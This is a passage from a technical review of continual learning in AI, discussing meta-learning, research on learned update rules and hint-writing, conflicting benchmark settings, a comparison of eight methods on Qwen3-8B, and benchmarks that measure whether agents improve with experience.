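The best argument for the single-breakthrough view is that a system could learn how to learn. A bookkeeper picks up facts about clients, skill with the software and her manager's preferences in much the same way. Each time, she has to notice what matters in her experience and retain it without disrupting what she already knows. If one training process made a system good at that, the system might gain all four components.

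Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) also supports the case for a general mechanism. As he summarized it for Sequoia Capital, researchers should build methods that improve with more computation, such as search and learning, and not be distracted by human knowledge. Hand-made rules for protecting weights or pruning notes look like the sort of thing he warns against. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, expected continual learning to arrive abruptly. In a reply to Patel's June 2025 essay, reprinted in the thezvi blog post *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he called its absence the sort of limitation that holds "until one day someone discovers a magic trick".

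### Two loops

Meta-learning has an inner loop that learns tasks and an outer loop that improves the inner one. Let φ stand for whatever the system changes as it learns, which may be weights, notes or both. After each experience e, the inner loop applies

φ ← U(φ, e; θ)

where U is the learning rule and θ is the set of numbers that control it, such as step sizes. The outer loop runs the inner loop through many practice careers, each a series of tasks, and adjusts θ to reduce

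outer loss = average over careers of (N + αR + βT)

N is the error on a new task after a few examples, R is the error on earlier tasks, and T is the error on later, related tasks. The objective therefore rewards quick adaptation, retention and transfer together, and α and β set the weights of the last two. If the careers involve different users, it also rewards personalization.

The two-weight model shows what an outer loop can discover. Its weights start at (1, 0), which is right for task A, and an ordinary training step of size 0.5 on task B spoils half the answer to A. Now give each weight its own step size, s₁ and s₂, and let the outer loop choose them. One step on B takes the weights to (1 − s₁, −s₂). With α = 1 and no later tasks, the outer loss is

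½(1 − s₁ − s₂)² + ½s₁²

At (0.5, 0.5) this is 0.125. It falls to zero at (0, 1), where a single step on B reaches (1, −1), which solves both tasks. Nobody told the system that task A depended on the first weight. Elastic weight consolidation protects that weight with a formula researchers derived by hand.

### Networks trained not to forget

Javed and White (2019) tried this on real networks in *Meta-Learning Representations for Continual Learning*, using Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Their method, OML, splits a network into one part that turns an image into features and another that turns features into an answer. In the inner loop, only the answering part learns, one image at a time. The outer loop shapes the features so that this learning damages earlier learning as little as possible. The resulting features were sparse, with few units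 responding to any one character, so different characters relied on largely different weights. The network could then learn up to 200 new characters in sequence with much less forgetting than networks with ordinary features.

*Learning to Continually Learn* (Beaulieu et al., 2020) added a second network that takes in each image and turns down features that don't matter for it. The system, ANML, learned 600 characters in sequence from 15 drawings each and still recognized most of them after all 9,000 updates. Its inner loop had run for only 20 updates at a time during training, so what it learned about learning carried over to a sequence 450 times as long.

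In *Automating Continual Learning* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2023), the outer loop determines more of the learning process, including how a network rewrites its own weights as it reads labelled examples. Titans and its relatives also update weights as they read, but their designers wrote the update rule. The training objective in *Automating Continual Learning* includes the network's performance on task A after it has learned task B, and the network forgot A when that part was left out. On a standard test that involves learning the ten digits two at a time, the network trained with the full objective beat hand-designed methods that keep no old examples.

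These are small networks that classify small images. Once OML's practice ends, its features stop changing, so it can learn only what those features can express. Javed told Sequoia Capital that earlier work on such ideas used a much more limited setting, where researchers assume a known distribution of problems.

### A skill of learning from one's own notes

Pretraining a language model also works as two loops, although nobody designed it to. Predicting the next token is easier for a model that adapts quickly to each document's names, style and subject. By 2020, GPT-3 could pick up a wide range of tasks from a few examples in its prompt. Training on this one objective had produced a general ability to learn, without a separate advance for each task, such as translation or arithmetic. The ability was broad from the start but shallow, which is why Patel treats it as a precedent for gradual progress.

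AI companies now hope to repeat this for work that takes many steps. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on Patel's site, describes their bet that training on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of varied environments will produce general problem-solving skills. Optimists expect those skills to make up for the lack of continual learning.

Patel had drawn the opposite conclusion in December 2025. Companies were paying for environments that trained AI models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel, which would be pointless if the AI models could soon learn such things on the job. He described a dinner with a biologist whose work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher there said that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel answered that human workers are valuable because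 nobody has to build a training pipeline for every such task in every laboratory.

A commenter under the essay suggests that enough varied environments might themselves produce the missing ability, doing for agency what pretraining did for common sense. The resulting agents would work things out as they went along in new situations and leave notes for themselves. The commenter is almost certainly Daniel Kokotajlo, since the comment explains what happens in *AI 2027* and closely resembles a reply to the June essay that thezvi prints under his name.

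He also describes a slower route that needs no such skill. A large group of AI agents could notice what it was bad at, build environments to practise in, and retrain its own models. Suppose a model needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn a job, but 20,000 copies are gathering that experience. Together they would learn the job 20 times as fast as a person. Kokotajlo accepts that this fails for skills like winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars.

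### Training a model to write hints

In *Connect the Dots*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested something close to the first of Kokotajlo's suggestions. They argue that ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to solve each task from scratch, so it does little to encourage learning from one task to the next. Their method instead trains the model on a whole series of tasks as a single unit. After each task, the model rewrites a short hint, which the program adds to the model's instructions for the next task. *Prosaic Continual Learning* had sketched a similar scheme but did not test it.

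In the simplest version, the model crosses a grid with holes in it by pressing buttons marked A to D. Each new environment assigns the four directions to the buttons at random, and the model isn't told which is which. A good hint records which direction each button moves the model.

The method gives each attempt the average score for that task and all later tasks in the series. Suppose one run fails the first task while finding out what the buttons do, then succeeds at the next three. Its first attempt gets (0 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75. Another run succeeds at the first task by luck, learns nothing, and scores 1, 0, 0 and 1 on the four tasks, so its first attempt gets 0.5. Training therefore favours the first run's opening attempt even though it failed, whereas scoring each task alone would have favoured the lucky success.

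Training raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 18% to 45% on the first task and from 28% to 76% on the fourth. The first-task rate can't go much higher, because a player who doesn't know the buttons may fall into a hole before learning them. The improvement from the first task to the fourth is a better sign of learning, and it grew from 10 points to 31. Results were similar on harder grids and in series of eight tasks, twice as long as those used in training.

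The model also improved in two environments it had not trained on, a game of combining elements and a simulated computer terminal. But in the terminal, it did no better on later tasks than on earlier ones. It had become better at individual tasks, but it did not learn from one to the next, probably because the tasks in each series had little in common.

Chen and colleagues then trained a 27-billion-parameter model to infer equations from data, control a noisy system and find efficient routes across a map. Before training, its own hints had made it worse at finding routes. Afterwards, it clearly beat a newer Qwen model of the same size and came close to the largest one. Both Qwen models had their extended reasoning turned off or set low, and the results all came from areas the trained model had practised. The researchers had trained a specialist for each area and then distilled the three into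 one model. An earlier attempt to train the smaller model on two games at once had been less stable.

### Sutton and Javed's single learner

Sutton and Javed want an agent that keeps learning from its own stream of experience and improves how it learns. Their design combines continual backpropagation with a learned step size for every weight, which applies the idea from the two-weight example on a very large scale.

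Cursor, a programming tool, already updates its autocomplete model's weights from users' actions, but in large batches that combine many people's work. Javed told Sequoia Capital that he wants to teach his own copy something specific without competing with 100,000 other people over what the model learns. This would make an ordinary network forget earlier learning, a problem he attributes to the algorithms and thinks better infrastructure would not fix.

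They base the programme on what they call the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is far more complex than any agent, partly because it contains other agents. An agent can have only rough approximations of the world, so it has to keep adjusting them to whichever part of the world it is in. Sutton therefore expects "a single design" but many minds, each with different knowledge.

They therefore have a low opinion of artificial training worlds, which they think will always be too small and partly wrong. Their interviewer objected that some self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation. Javed replied that large teams of engineers build those simulators and correct them whenever they don't match real roads, and that an agent should build and correct its own simulator. So the most prominent supporters of one general learner reject the simulated experience that the AI companies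 are counting on.

The programme also requires several advances. Sutton's Alberta Plan of 2022 has twelve steps. He considers the second, continual learning in deep networks, almost the most important because it makes the others possible, but the later steps include finding useful abstractions and planning with them. Javed expects the new algorithms to perform worse than existing ones at first, and thinks the large companies are too committed to their products to accept that. If a small company improved such an approach for years and then overtook the leading models, the change would still seem sudden to most users of those models.

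### Beyond the practice careers

A learned rule depends on the careers it was trained on. In the two-weight example, the outer loop set the first weight's step size to zero because changing that weight never helped. Suppose the firm reverses its policy, so that the correct answer to task A's input becomes 0. The model would have to change its first weight, but it can't, however many examples it gets. A hand-made rule with equal step sizes would have let it learn the new policy in a few steps.

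ANML worked on much longer sequences than it had trained on, but they contained more of the same material. *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents* concludes that a learned algorithm needs a wide range of challenging environments to work widely. Run and Ding point out that even success on unfamiliar tasks is not enough, because an agent may learn a new environment well and then fail to notice when it changes. The buttons in Chen and colleagues' game keep their meanings throughout a series, whereas real employers change their rules. The researchers leave environments that change in this way to future work.

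A model with frozen weights is also limited in what it can learn, whatever its training. Algorithm distillation trains a model on records of another system learning, so that it imitates the improvement. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* objects that the other system may have changed its weights millions of times, and that a model can't reproduce the effect of those changes in its activations alone. A reply points out that the model can also write notes to itself. Notes help only with what can be written down, so for other skills the outer loop would also have to train how the model changes its weights.

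### Simulating a year of work

Practice careers would have to be long for the outer loop to reward memory that lasts for months. At 12.5 million tokens per working year, simulating 10,000 working years with eight attempts at each would take a trillion tokens, which is less than companies already use to pretrain models.

Waiting may be a bigger problem than volume. At 50 tokens a second, one simulated year takes almost three days. The attempts can run in parallel, but each round of training has to start from the model the last round produced, so 100 rounds would take about 290 days. An agent that mostly reads would finish sooner, since models process input much faster than they generate output. Chen and colleagues score every task, so feedback doesn't become rarer as a career gets longer, but it would still be hard to tell whether a note from January helped in October.

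The simulation also needs a believable manager, builder and bakery. Sutton gives what is going on in other people's minds as an example of something no synthetic data can supply, and much of a bookkeeper's correspondence depends on it. Companies could use real work instead, but then a year of experience would take a year to collect. Ten thousand deployed copies could each complete a first month of work within a month, but none would reach its twelfth month any sooner.

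### Demands that conflict

A single objective can contain conflicting demands, but it has to settle them somehow. Take the firm's reversed policy again and suppose the outer loss counts both the old answer, 1, and the new one, 0. After one step of size s, the model answers 1 − s. The loss is

½(1 − s)² + (α/2)s²

and the best step size is s = 1/(1 + α). With α = 1, the model answers 0.5, which is wrong under both policies. With α = 3, it answers 0.75, which is closer to the old policy but still wrong. A developer who fixes α in advance is deciding how stubborn the agent will be before knowing whether this firm's changes are permanent.

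A more capable learner could infer from the situation what kind of learning is needed. People know that "from now on" and "just this once" call for different kinds, and an outer loop could train the same judgement if its careers included both. This is the best reply that defenders of the single-breakthrough view have, and nothing in the mathematics rules it out.

However, outer loops have so far tended to produce the abilities they reward and little else. The self-rewriting network forgot old tasks until its objective included them. SEAL, which also has two loops, rewarded a model for learning the current passage, and the model's knowledge of earlier passages faded. Developers may therefore have to add one demand at a time and build environments that test each one. The components of continual learning would then arrive separately, even though one mechanism produced them all.

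### A result that would favour one mechanism

It would be strong evidence for the single-breakthrough view if one change to training improved all four components in areas the training had not covered. Suppose developers trained a model on games and programming, then put it to work in an accounting firm. It would have to remember a disputed invoice months later, close the books faster each month, respond correctly to two managers with opposite preferences, and keep its other abilities. Developers would need to compare it with an otherwise identical model that had received the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning. Its advantage over that model would also have to grow with time on the job, since a higher score on the first day could just mean it was more capable to begin with.

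Existing results meet parts of this standard. *AMAGO* (Grigsby et al., 2024) reports strong results from one training method on both rapid adaptation and long-term memory. This shows that one method can train both abilities, but not that training one produces the other. Chen and colleagues' hints contain both facts about an environment and ways of dealing with it, so they combine memory with some skill. A game's hidden button assignment also resembles a user's unstated preference. The researchers ask whether training on games could produce a better personal assistant, but they have not yet tried it.

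## Incompatible research settings, and a common test of eight methods

To find out whether one mechanism can supply several components, researchers would have to test many methods under the same rules. For most of the field's history, groups have instead given their systems different problems and resources, and a method that did best in one group's tests often did badly in another's. This could mean that continual learning is several problems, or that researchers have divided one problem in ways that suit their own methods.

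### Three questions about the same digits

Suppose a network learns to recognize handwritten digits two at a time, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. A tester then shows it a 2. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of continual learning by what information the tester gives with the image and what answer the network must produce.

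- In task-incremental learning, the tester reveals that the image comes from the second pair, so the network only has to choose between 2 and 3.
- In domain-incremental learning, the tester doesn't name the pair but asks the same question about every image, such as whether the digit is even or odd.
- In class-incremental learning, the tester asks which of the ten digits it is.

An accounting agent could encounter all three settings. It might always be told which client's books it is working on, or check invoices for errors regardless of client, or sort payments into a growing list of categories.

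The table gives average accuracy on all five pairs after training on the last one. The replay method kept 100 images of each digit.

| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.3% | 60.1% | 19.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 99.1% | 63.0% | 20.6% |
| Replay of stored images | 99.0% | 93.8% | 88.8% |
| Training on all digits together | 99.7% | 98.6% | 98.2% |

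Elastic weight consolidation, which protects the weights that mattered for earlier tasks, is nearly perfect at task-incremental learning but fails at class-incremental learning. It scores about 20% there, the same as a network that could recognize only the last two digits it was trained on.

Van de Ven and colleagues suggest a reason. The network learns to tell 0 from 1 and later 2 from 3, and protecting its weights can preserve both abilities. But it never sees a 1 and a 2 in the same stage of training, so it has no chance to learn the difference between them. Replay lets it learn the difference by mixing old digits with new ones. Another method, which scored 93.8%, builds a separate model of what each digit looks like and compares each new image with all ten.

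In an earlier paper, *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019), two of the same researchers noted that some groups had reported good results for elastic weight consolidation and others had reported dramatic failures. Differences in what the tester reveals can produce such contradictions, but they don't explain everything. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had success with the method on scrambled digits, which are most naturally a domain-incremental problem, yet it barely beat ordinary training on even and odd digits, another domain-incremental problem.

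The high task-incremental scores are also less impressive than they look. Dividing the available weights among five small networks, one for each pair, gave 99.6% accuracy, better than either elastic weight consolidation or replay. Like personal adapters, separate networks can't overwrite each other, but they also can't use what the others have learned. Van de Ven and colleagues therefore think methods in this setting should have to show positive transfer.

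### Storage, computing time and the order of lessons

Tests also differ in what a system may keep. *GDumb* (Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, 2020) showed how much this matters with a deliberately crude method. The method fills a memory with images and tries to hold equal numbers from each category. If the memory is full and an image arrives from a category with too few examples, the new image replaces a random one from the largest category. When asked to classify something, the system trains a new network from scratch on only the stored images.

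In one class-incremental test on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories, GDumb scored 61.3% with 1,000 stored images, while the best specialized method scored 49.3%. But GDumb's rank depended heavily on the rules. The table compares it with iCaRL, which also stores examples and assigns a new image to the category whose stored examples it most resembles.

| Test | Stored images | GDumb | iCaRL |
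|---|---|---|---|
| 100 categories, five at a time | 2,000 | 45.2% | 58.8% |
| 50 categories first, then one at a time | 1,000 rising to 2,000 | 58.4% | 44.2% |
| Task-incremental test, smaller memory | 4,500 | 45.5% | 48.6% |
| Task-incremental test, larger memory | 9,000 | 57.3% | 49.9% |

The two tests with 100 categories use the same photographs, but GDumb goes from 14 points behind to 14 points ahead. Prabhu and colleagues suggest that methods which correct a network's bias towards recent categories benefit when categories arrive in a few large groups and get worse when they arrive in many small steps. In the task-incremental test, doubling the memory reversed the order, although GDumb used a different network from its rivals there. If privacy rules forbade storing any images, GDumb could not run. PackNet, which reserves weights for each task and stores no images, scored 56.0% on the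 task-incremental test, but it has to be told which task each image belongs to.

Some tests allow a method to use each new example only once, to favour fast learners, but this does not limit computing time. A method called GEM follows the rule but solves an optimization problem at every update. In one comparison, GEM took 5,238 seconds to train, while GDumb took 60 seconds on a slower chip. But an agent that used GDumb to learn and work all day would have to repeat that training whenever it needed to use something new.

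*Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (2024) found that features generated at random from an image's pixels consistently beat those that deep networks learned using methods designed for a continuous stream. Together with GDumb's results, this suggests that a record score in one setting often reflected the rules of the test more than an ability to learn continually.

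### Stages of language model training

Research on language models has its own divisions. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, divides it by stage of training.

- Continual pretraining adds new text, such as this year's tax law. The main risk is that the model loses general knowledge.
- Continual fine-tuning, which includes instruction tuning, aims to add a skill, such as reconciling accounts, without weakening the others.
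- Continual alignment updates the model's behaviour as people's preferences and safety rules change.

A method that suits one training stage may not suit the next. According to the survey, replay remains competitive in pretraining despite the storage it needs, while separate modules work best in fine-tuning. In alignment, perfect retention could even be a flaw. If the firm withdraws its rule about reminders, the agent should stop following it, and replaying old examples of the rule would do harm.

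### Different problems or research habits

Some of these divisions reflect real differences between problems. Choosing among ten digits requires comparing digits from different pairs, which is unnecessary when the pair is known, and no refinement of elastic weight consolidation would supply those comparisons. A firm that has to delete its clients' emails can't use a method that replays them.

Other incompatibilities come from habit. Researchers often made their tests by splitting existing image collections by category, which is convenient but seldom produces a realistic domain-incremental problem, and that may be the least studied of the three settings. *Parameter-Efficient Continual Fine-Tuning* (Coleman, Quarantiello and colleagues, 2025) describes how research on continual learning and research on adapters developed independently. Continual learning researchers often assumed that a method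 could change every weight, while adapter researchers usually assumed that all the training data was available at once. A firm that wants to add to a large model month by month can't make either assumption. The paper lists six settings now in use, including ones where old categories return or tasks blend into each other.

Replay provides the best evidence that one method can work across settings. It was the only strategy to rank among the top performers in all three of van de Ven and colleagues' scenarios. However, those scenarios mostly measure whether a network can still classify what it learned earlier, so they mainly test resistance to forgetting. They don't test whether a system can remember a particular event or adapt to one person. The field's fragmentation is weak evidence that continual learning is a family of partial capabilities, because most of the divisions lie within one component,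 resistance to forgetting.

Twenty-three researchers met at a seminar in October 2025 to discuss continual learning in large pretrained models. Their report, *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era* (Kanan, Mundt and colleagues), describes current benchmarks as often artificial and insufficient, and says that systematic large-scale comparisons of methods are largely missing. One reason is that testing a large model thoroughly can cost more than fine-tuning it. In a talk at the seminar, Kanan argued that researchers should aim to maximize retained competence and forward transfer for a given amount of computation, rather than to minimize forgetting.

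### A shared protocol for language models

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, from July 2026, compares eight methods on several kinds of change. GEPA and ACE edit text in the model's context. Supervised fine-tuning and SDFT train the weights on examples, while GRPO and a method labelled SDPO train them on the model's own attempts. Cartridges and In-Place Test-Time Training compress material into a small store or a temporary update. All but one of the tests used Qwen3-8B with its extended reasoning turned off.

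Each method goes through K stages in a fixed order and may change the model's weights, prompt or memory between them. After each stage, the researchers test it on every stage. Let R(i, j) be its accuracy on stage j after it has trained on stage i, and R(0, j) its accuracy before any training. Then

backward transfer = [1/(K − 1)] × Σ [R(K, k) − R(k, k)], for k from 1 to K − 1

forward transfer = [1/(K − 1)] × Σ [R(k − 1, k) − R(0, k)], for k from 2 to K

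Suppose the agent learns invoices, payroll and tax returns in that order. Its accuracy on invoices falls from 60% just after that stage to 50% at the end, and its accuracy on payroll falls from 55% to 52%. Backward transfer is the average of −10 and −3, or −6.5 points, so the agent has forgotten something. Practice on invoices had raised its payroll accuracy from 30% to 35% before it studied payroll, but its accuracy on tax returns had fallen from 50% to 48% before it studied those. Forward transfer is the average of +5 and −2, or +1.5 points.

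A method that learns nothing scores zero on both measures, so a fair comparison also needs to include how much each method gains on a stage when it learns it. The paper mainly reports accuracy after each stage, which shows both measures and this gain.

The eight methods were not tested under entirely equal conditions. The four that train all the weights shared a budget of about 16 updates per stage, while the others followed their own procedures. Cartridges and In-Place training also used material from every stage so far, whereas GEPA and ACE had no access to old examples. GDumb showed that access to old data can change how methods rank.

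### New domains

The agent first learned to use software tools, then to answer FinQA's numerical questions about financial reports, and then to answer biology questions. Each stage had 500 training examples. GEPA gained almost 40 points on FinQA during the FinQA stage and lost nearly all of them during the biology stage. ACE's score also rose and fell, a little less sharply. SDFT was the only method that finished at or above its starting score in all three domains. The two compression methods' scores stayed flat or declined.

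GEPA never changed the model's weights, although its collapse looks like catastrophic forgetting. The protocol carried one prompt forward, and GEPA rewrote it for biology. FinQA answers had to appear in a box and biology answers between tags, and a right answer in the wrong format scored zero. The new prompt may therefore have harmed the formatting more than the financial reasoning. A firm could avoid the loss by saving the FinQA prompt and reloading it for financial questions, much as using a separate network for each task avoids forgetting when the tester reveals the task.

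### Changed facts

The researchers compared four copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. At each of three stages, the methods trained on 500 facts that had changed, or on the articles containing them. The researchers then tested them on 50 changed facts and 50 that had stayed the same throughout, such as where the writer Jibra'il Dallal died.

SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GEPA did best on changed facts, reaching 0.24 at the last stage, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Its lead is hard to interpret because the researchers rewarded it on the validation set of changed facts. GRPO averaged 1.6 points above the untrained model on changed facts, with a best gain of 6.2 points, and did not lose unchanged facts. The researchers call the failure to update some facts without disturbing others "catastrophic memorizing".

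An appendix weakens the result for SDFT. Many of the Wikipedia edits had only reformatted a name or reordered a list, so the researchers repeated the test with edits that changed a clear fact, and gave credit for partly correct answers. SDFT no longer declined on unchanged facts. Neither it nor ordinary fine-tuning did any harm, but both learned hardly any of the changed facts. GRPO and SDPO both reached about 0.22 on the last set of changes, compared with about 0.17 for the untrained model. The more reliable finding is that reinforcement learning updated facts slightly better than supervised training did, but none of the methods that train the weights updated them well.

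### A noisy trend

In the financial test, the model read a company's annual report and predicted whether its share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. It trained on reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time. Any signal in a single report is weak, because prices also respond to many things that no report mentions.

SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 0.62, while its accuracy on past years stayed near 0.50. Cartridges scored between 0.55 and 0.58 on both. GRPO got worse on both, probably because it often rewarded reasoning that had reached the right answer by luck. ACE fitted past years better but failed on future ones, and GEPA produced generic advice about financial analysis that didn't help.

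These differences rest on very few reports. Each year had 50 test reports, and the last future score can cover only 2020, so a score of 0.62 means about 31 correct answers out of 50. Coin tosses would score at least that well about 6% of the time. A model that had learned to give the more common answer could also score above 50%. The test shows clearly that noisy rewards can mislead GRPO, but it is much weaker evidence that SDFT found a lasting pattern.

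### Chains of web tasks

The final test used copies of web applications, including Gmail and PayPal. In one chain of steps, the agent had to create a label, rename it and apply it to a particular email. A program checked the state of the application after every step, and the chain counted as a success only if every step succeeded.

ACE raised success on three-step Gmail chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. If the steps were equally hard and independent, success on each step would have risen from about 69% to 77%. In this test, however, ACE ran on the larger Qwen3-32B, and there were no separate test chains, so its playbook may have helped with chains it had already attempted.

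Fine-tuning on successful runs by larger models raised Qwen3-8B's score from zero to 40.0% on three-step chains, and to 6.7% on ten-step chains. This shows that a small model can learn from a stronger model's experience, which is different from improving through its own. The researchers didn't test the other six methods on these tasks, so these results can't be used to rank them.

### What SDFT and SDPO mean here

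More seriously, the paper describes SDPO inconsistently. It defines the name as "sequential DPO". DPO, or direct preference optimization, trains a model on pairs of answers to prefer the better one, and the appendix also describes training on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring attempts. But the conclusions group SDPO with self-distillation, and the paper cites Hübotter and colleagues for the method. Their SDPO stands for Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, which relies on a teacher that has read the feedback.

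These are different learning signals. A preference pair shows only that one answer is better than another, while such a teacher can penalize particular words. If the appendix describes what the researchers ran, their SDPO results are evidence about preference training and only weak evidence about self-distillation from feedback.

The researchers also altered SDFT by using the model from the end of the previous stage as the teacher, to keep the student close to its earlier behaviour. Shenfeld and colleagues' original version learned new facts well, so this change may partly explain why SDFT learned them less readily here. If so, the weakness would come from this adaptation rather than from self-distillation in general.

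### From eight methods to every method

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* concludes that continual learning is "not a single capability", because different kinds of change require different kinds of update. This reasoning is sound, since no single learning rate can capture both a general habit and the latest event, as the example of the builder's payment times showed. A model needs to average share prices slowly over many examples, but when a fact is revised, it needs to replace the old version quickly and completely.

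This limits a system that updates everything the same way, but not one that recognizes what kind of change it faces, which supporters of meta-learning hope to build. None of the eight methods was tested on this ability, because the researchers chose the update rule in advance.

The study also mainly tested one small model. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, SDFT's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning grew with model size, so the ranking might differ for larger models. The study's researchers warn against treating their results as a definitive ranking.

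The common test also did not combine any of the eight methods. An agent could keep changed facts in notes, store a separate prompt for each kind of work, and train its weights only on skills it uses often. Kanan and colleagues recommend a similar system, in which a model adapts quickly through its context and periodically distils what it has learned into its weights. Such a system would contain several mechanisms, which is consistent with the piecemeal view, but its abilities might still become useful at about the same time.

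No tested method handled every kind of change, but this does not show that no method could. The study also did not test personalization. Each training stage took no more than an hour on eight H100 chips, so a large laboratory could easily repeat the experiment with a stronger model, more test questions and combined methods.

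## Measuring whether agents improve with experience

Most benchmarks don't show whether an agent improves with experience, because they set each problem separately and average the results. An accounting agent that gets 90% of its accounts right may have learned a great deal on the job, or it may have been that accurate from the start. Setting the problems one after another isn't enough to show learning. In a talk printed in Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), the Berkeley researcher Parth Asawa points out that ordinary benchmark problems have little in common, so solving the first question in a mathematics contest hardly helps with the second. A rising score may also mean that the later problems were easier.

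The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 tasks from 89 professional roles. Each task has five assignments that build on one another, and an agent must pass one to reach the next. The best of 17 systems, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. But an agent gets the same score whether it failed an assignment because it forgot something or because the work was too hard for it. When agents could revise a failed assignment once after feedback, the share they passed rose by a median of 5.3 percentage points. This shows that they could use a correction immediately, but not that they would remember it in the next job.

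### Gain over a fresh start

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, run each system twice on the same problems. In the stateful run, the system keeps whatever it has stored from one problem to the next. In the stateless run, it starts afresh every time. The normalized gain is

gain = (stateful score − stateless score) / (maximum score − stateless score)

Suppose an agent averages 0.40 when it starts fresh and 0.55 when it keeps its experience, and the maximum score is 1. Its gain is 0.15/0.60 = 0.25, so experience produced a quarter of the possible improvement. An agent that scores 0.80 either way performs better but has a gain of zero.

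The gain doesn't measure the absolute size of the improvement. An agent that goes from 0.90 to 0.925 also has a gain of 0.25. A weak system may also improve more easily because it has more simple mistakes to correct. Asawa therefore reports the score and the cost alongside the gain.

The benchmark has six series of problems, each with something to discover that a model could not know from its training. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about a database of Amazon products and reviews. The column names are cryptic, and the agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer scores 1 minus the share of those queries the agent used, so a correct answer after three queries scores 0.8. A wrong answer scores zero. An agent that remembers that "vrf" marks a verified purchase, and that prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else, needs fewer queries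 on later questions.

After question 20, the database changes. Electronics products get a second price column with updated prices, but the old column stays. One table gets a new name and loses some rows, and 30% of the values in a date column disappear. An agent that trusts all its old notes may read an outdated price without getting an error. Asawa and colleagues found that agents often held on to mistaken early beliefs even after feedback showed their answers were wrong.

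### Plain context against memory systems

The simplest approach, keeping the full history in the context window, produced the highest gain. The table shows the average gain over all six series for the two models the researchers tested most widely.

| Form of memory | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | 25.4% | 20.1% |
| Notebook that the model edits | 18.2% | 7.8% |
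| Claude Code or Codex, which condense long histories | 23.9% | 14.6% |
| Mem0, which extracts facts and retrieves relevant ones | not tested | 20.2% |
| ACE, which keeps a playbook of lessons | not tested | 8.6% |

Part of the gap between 25.4% and ACE's 8.6% comes from the different models. When both used GPT-5.4, the full history scored 20.1% and ACE scored 8.6%, and ACE cost more than three times as much to run. One memory system, Mem0, did as well as the full history. The 95% interval for GPT-5.4 with its full history runs from 11% to 29%, so small differences in this table are weak evidence that one system is better than another.

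The figures on the online leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, are somewhat different. Sonnet gains 24.1% with its full history, 18.2% with its notebook and 7.7% with ACE. Other results differ more, with the notebook's gain with GPT-5.4 at 15.6%, twice the figure in the paper, and Mem0 ahead of the full history by 22.4% to 18.9%. The leaderboard has no results for models newer than Claude Opus 4.7, although the same page lists GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 on other benchmarks. *Routed Continual Learning* (2026) reports results for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a similar scale, but its scores are not comparable with these because it mixes problems from several sources and the system has to work out which past experience is relevant.

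Averages also hide large differences between the series. Sonnet with its full history clearly learned to forecast furniture sales and to map radio transmitters, but improved little at poker, fixing software bugs or combining medical studies. Even in sales forecasting, agents could learn badly. Asawa describes one that lowered a forecast after being told it was too high, then went back to the first number after being told the new one was too low.

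Asawa and colleagues also divided the gain into stability and plasticity. They measured stability on the first problem after conditions changed, when only older experience could help, and plasticity on the problems that followed. Sonnet's notebook scored highest on stability but adapted less well to new information. Full histories and Claude Code adapted fastest. ACE showed almost no gain in stability.

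Each series contains 12 to 120 problems. Asawa doesn't know whether plain context would still do well over hundreds or thousands of problems, where the history would eventually outgrow the context window. There is no human score to compare with a 25% gain, though Snorkel AI is helping measure how people do on some of the tasks.

The research group Epoch AI tests models' skill across repeated games of the card game Earthborne Rangers in its benchmark EBR-bench. When the benchmark launched in July 2026, the models showed no improvement across games.

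### Practised tasks and new ones

An agent may improve over a series of tasks because it has learned something general or because it remembers particular solutions. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary series, where earlier solutions might not help later, with series built so that parts of earlier solutions could be reused. The ordinary series hardly distinguished one memory design from another, while the specially built series showed clearer differences in how well the designs took in new experience. On ordinary series and on separate test tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made the agent worse.

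*Is One Score Enough?* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between practised and new problems. In one method, a model attempts each problem several times and writes down lessons. This raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy over a series of mathematics problems from 68.6% to 80.2%, but on new problems afterwards, the model scored 67.5% with or without the lessons. Some of the improvement during the series probably came from the extra attempts, which raise the chance of solving the current problem even if the model remembers nothing.

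Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026), in *Continual-ARC*, separate the two kinds of learning with ARC's coloured-grid puzzles. Their series contains 25 puzzles, each of which comes back until the agent has met it eight times, often after a long gap. The rule stays the same but the grid is new each time, so a remembered answer is useless. The agent pays one point for each example it asks to see and one for each wrong answer, while failing a puzzle costs 16 points. At the end, the researchers freeze the system and test it on new grids for the 25 practised puzzles and on 100 puzzles it has never met. The score is

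share saved = (cost without memory − cost with memory) / cost without memory

If a puzzle costs four points without memory and one with it, the agent has saved 0.75.

| System | Saved on practised puzzles | Saved on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, own notes | −0.01 | −0.01 |
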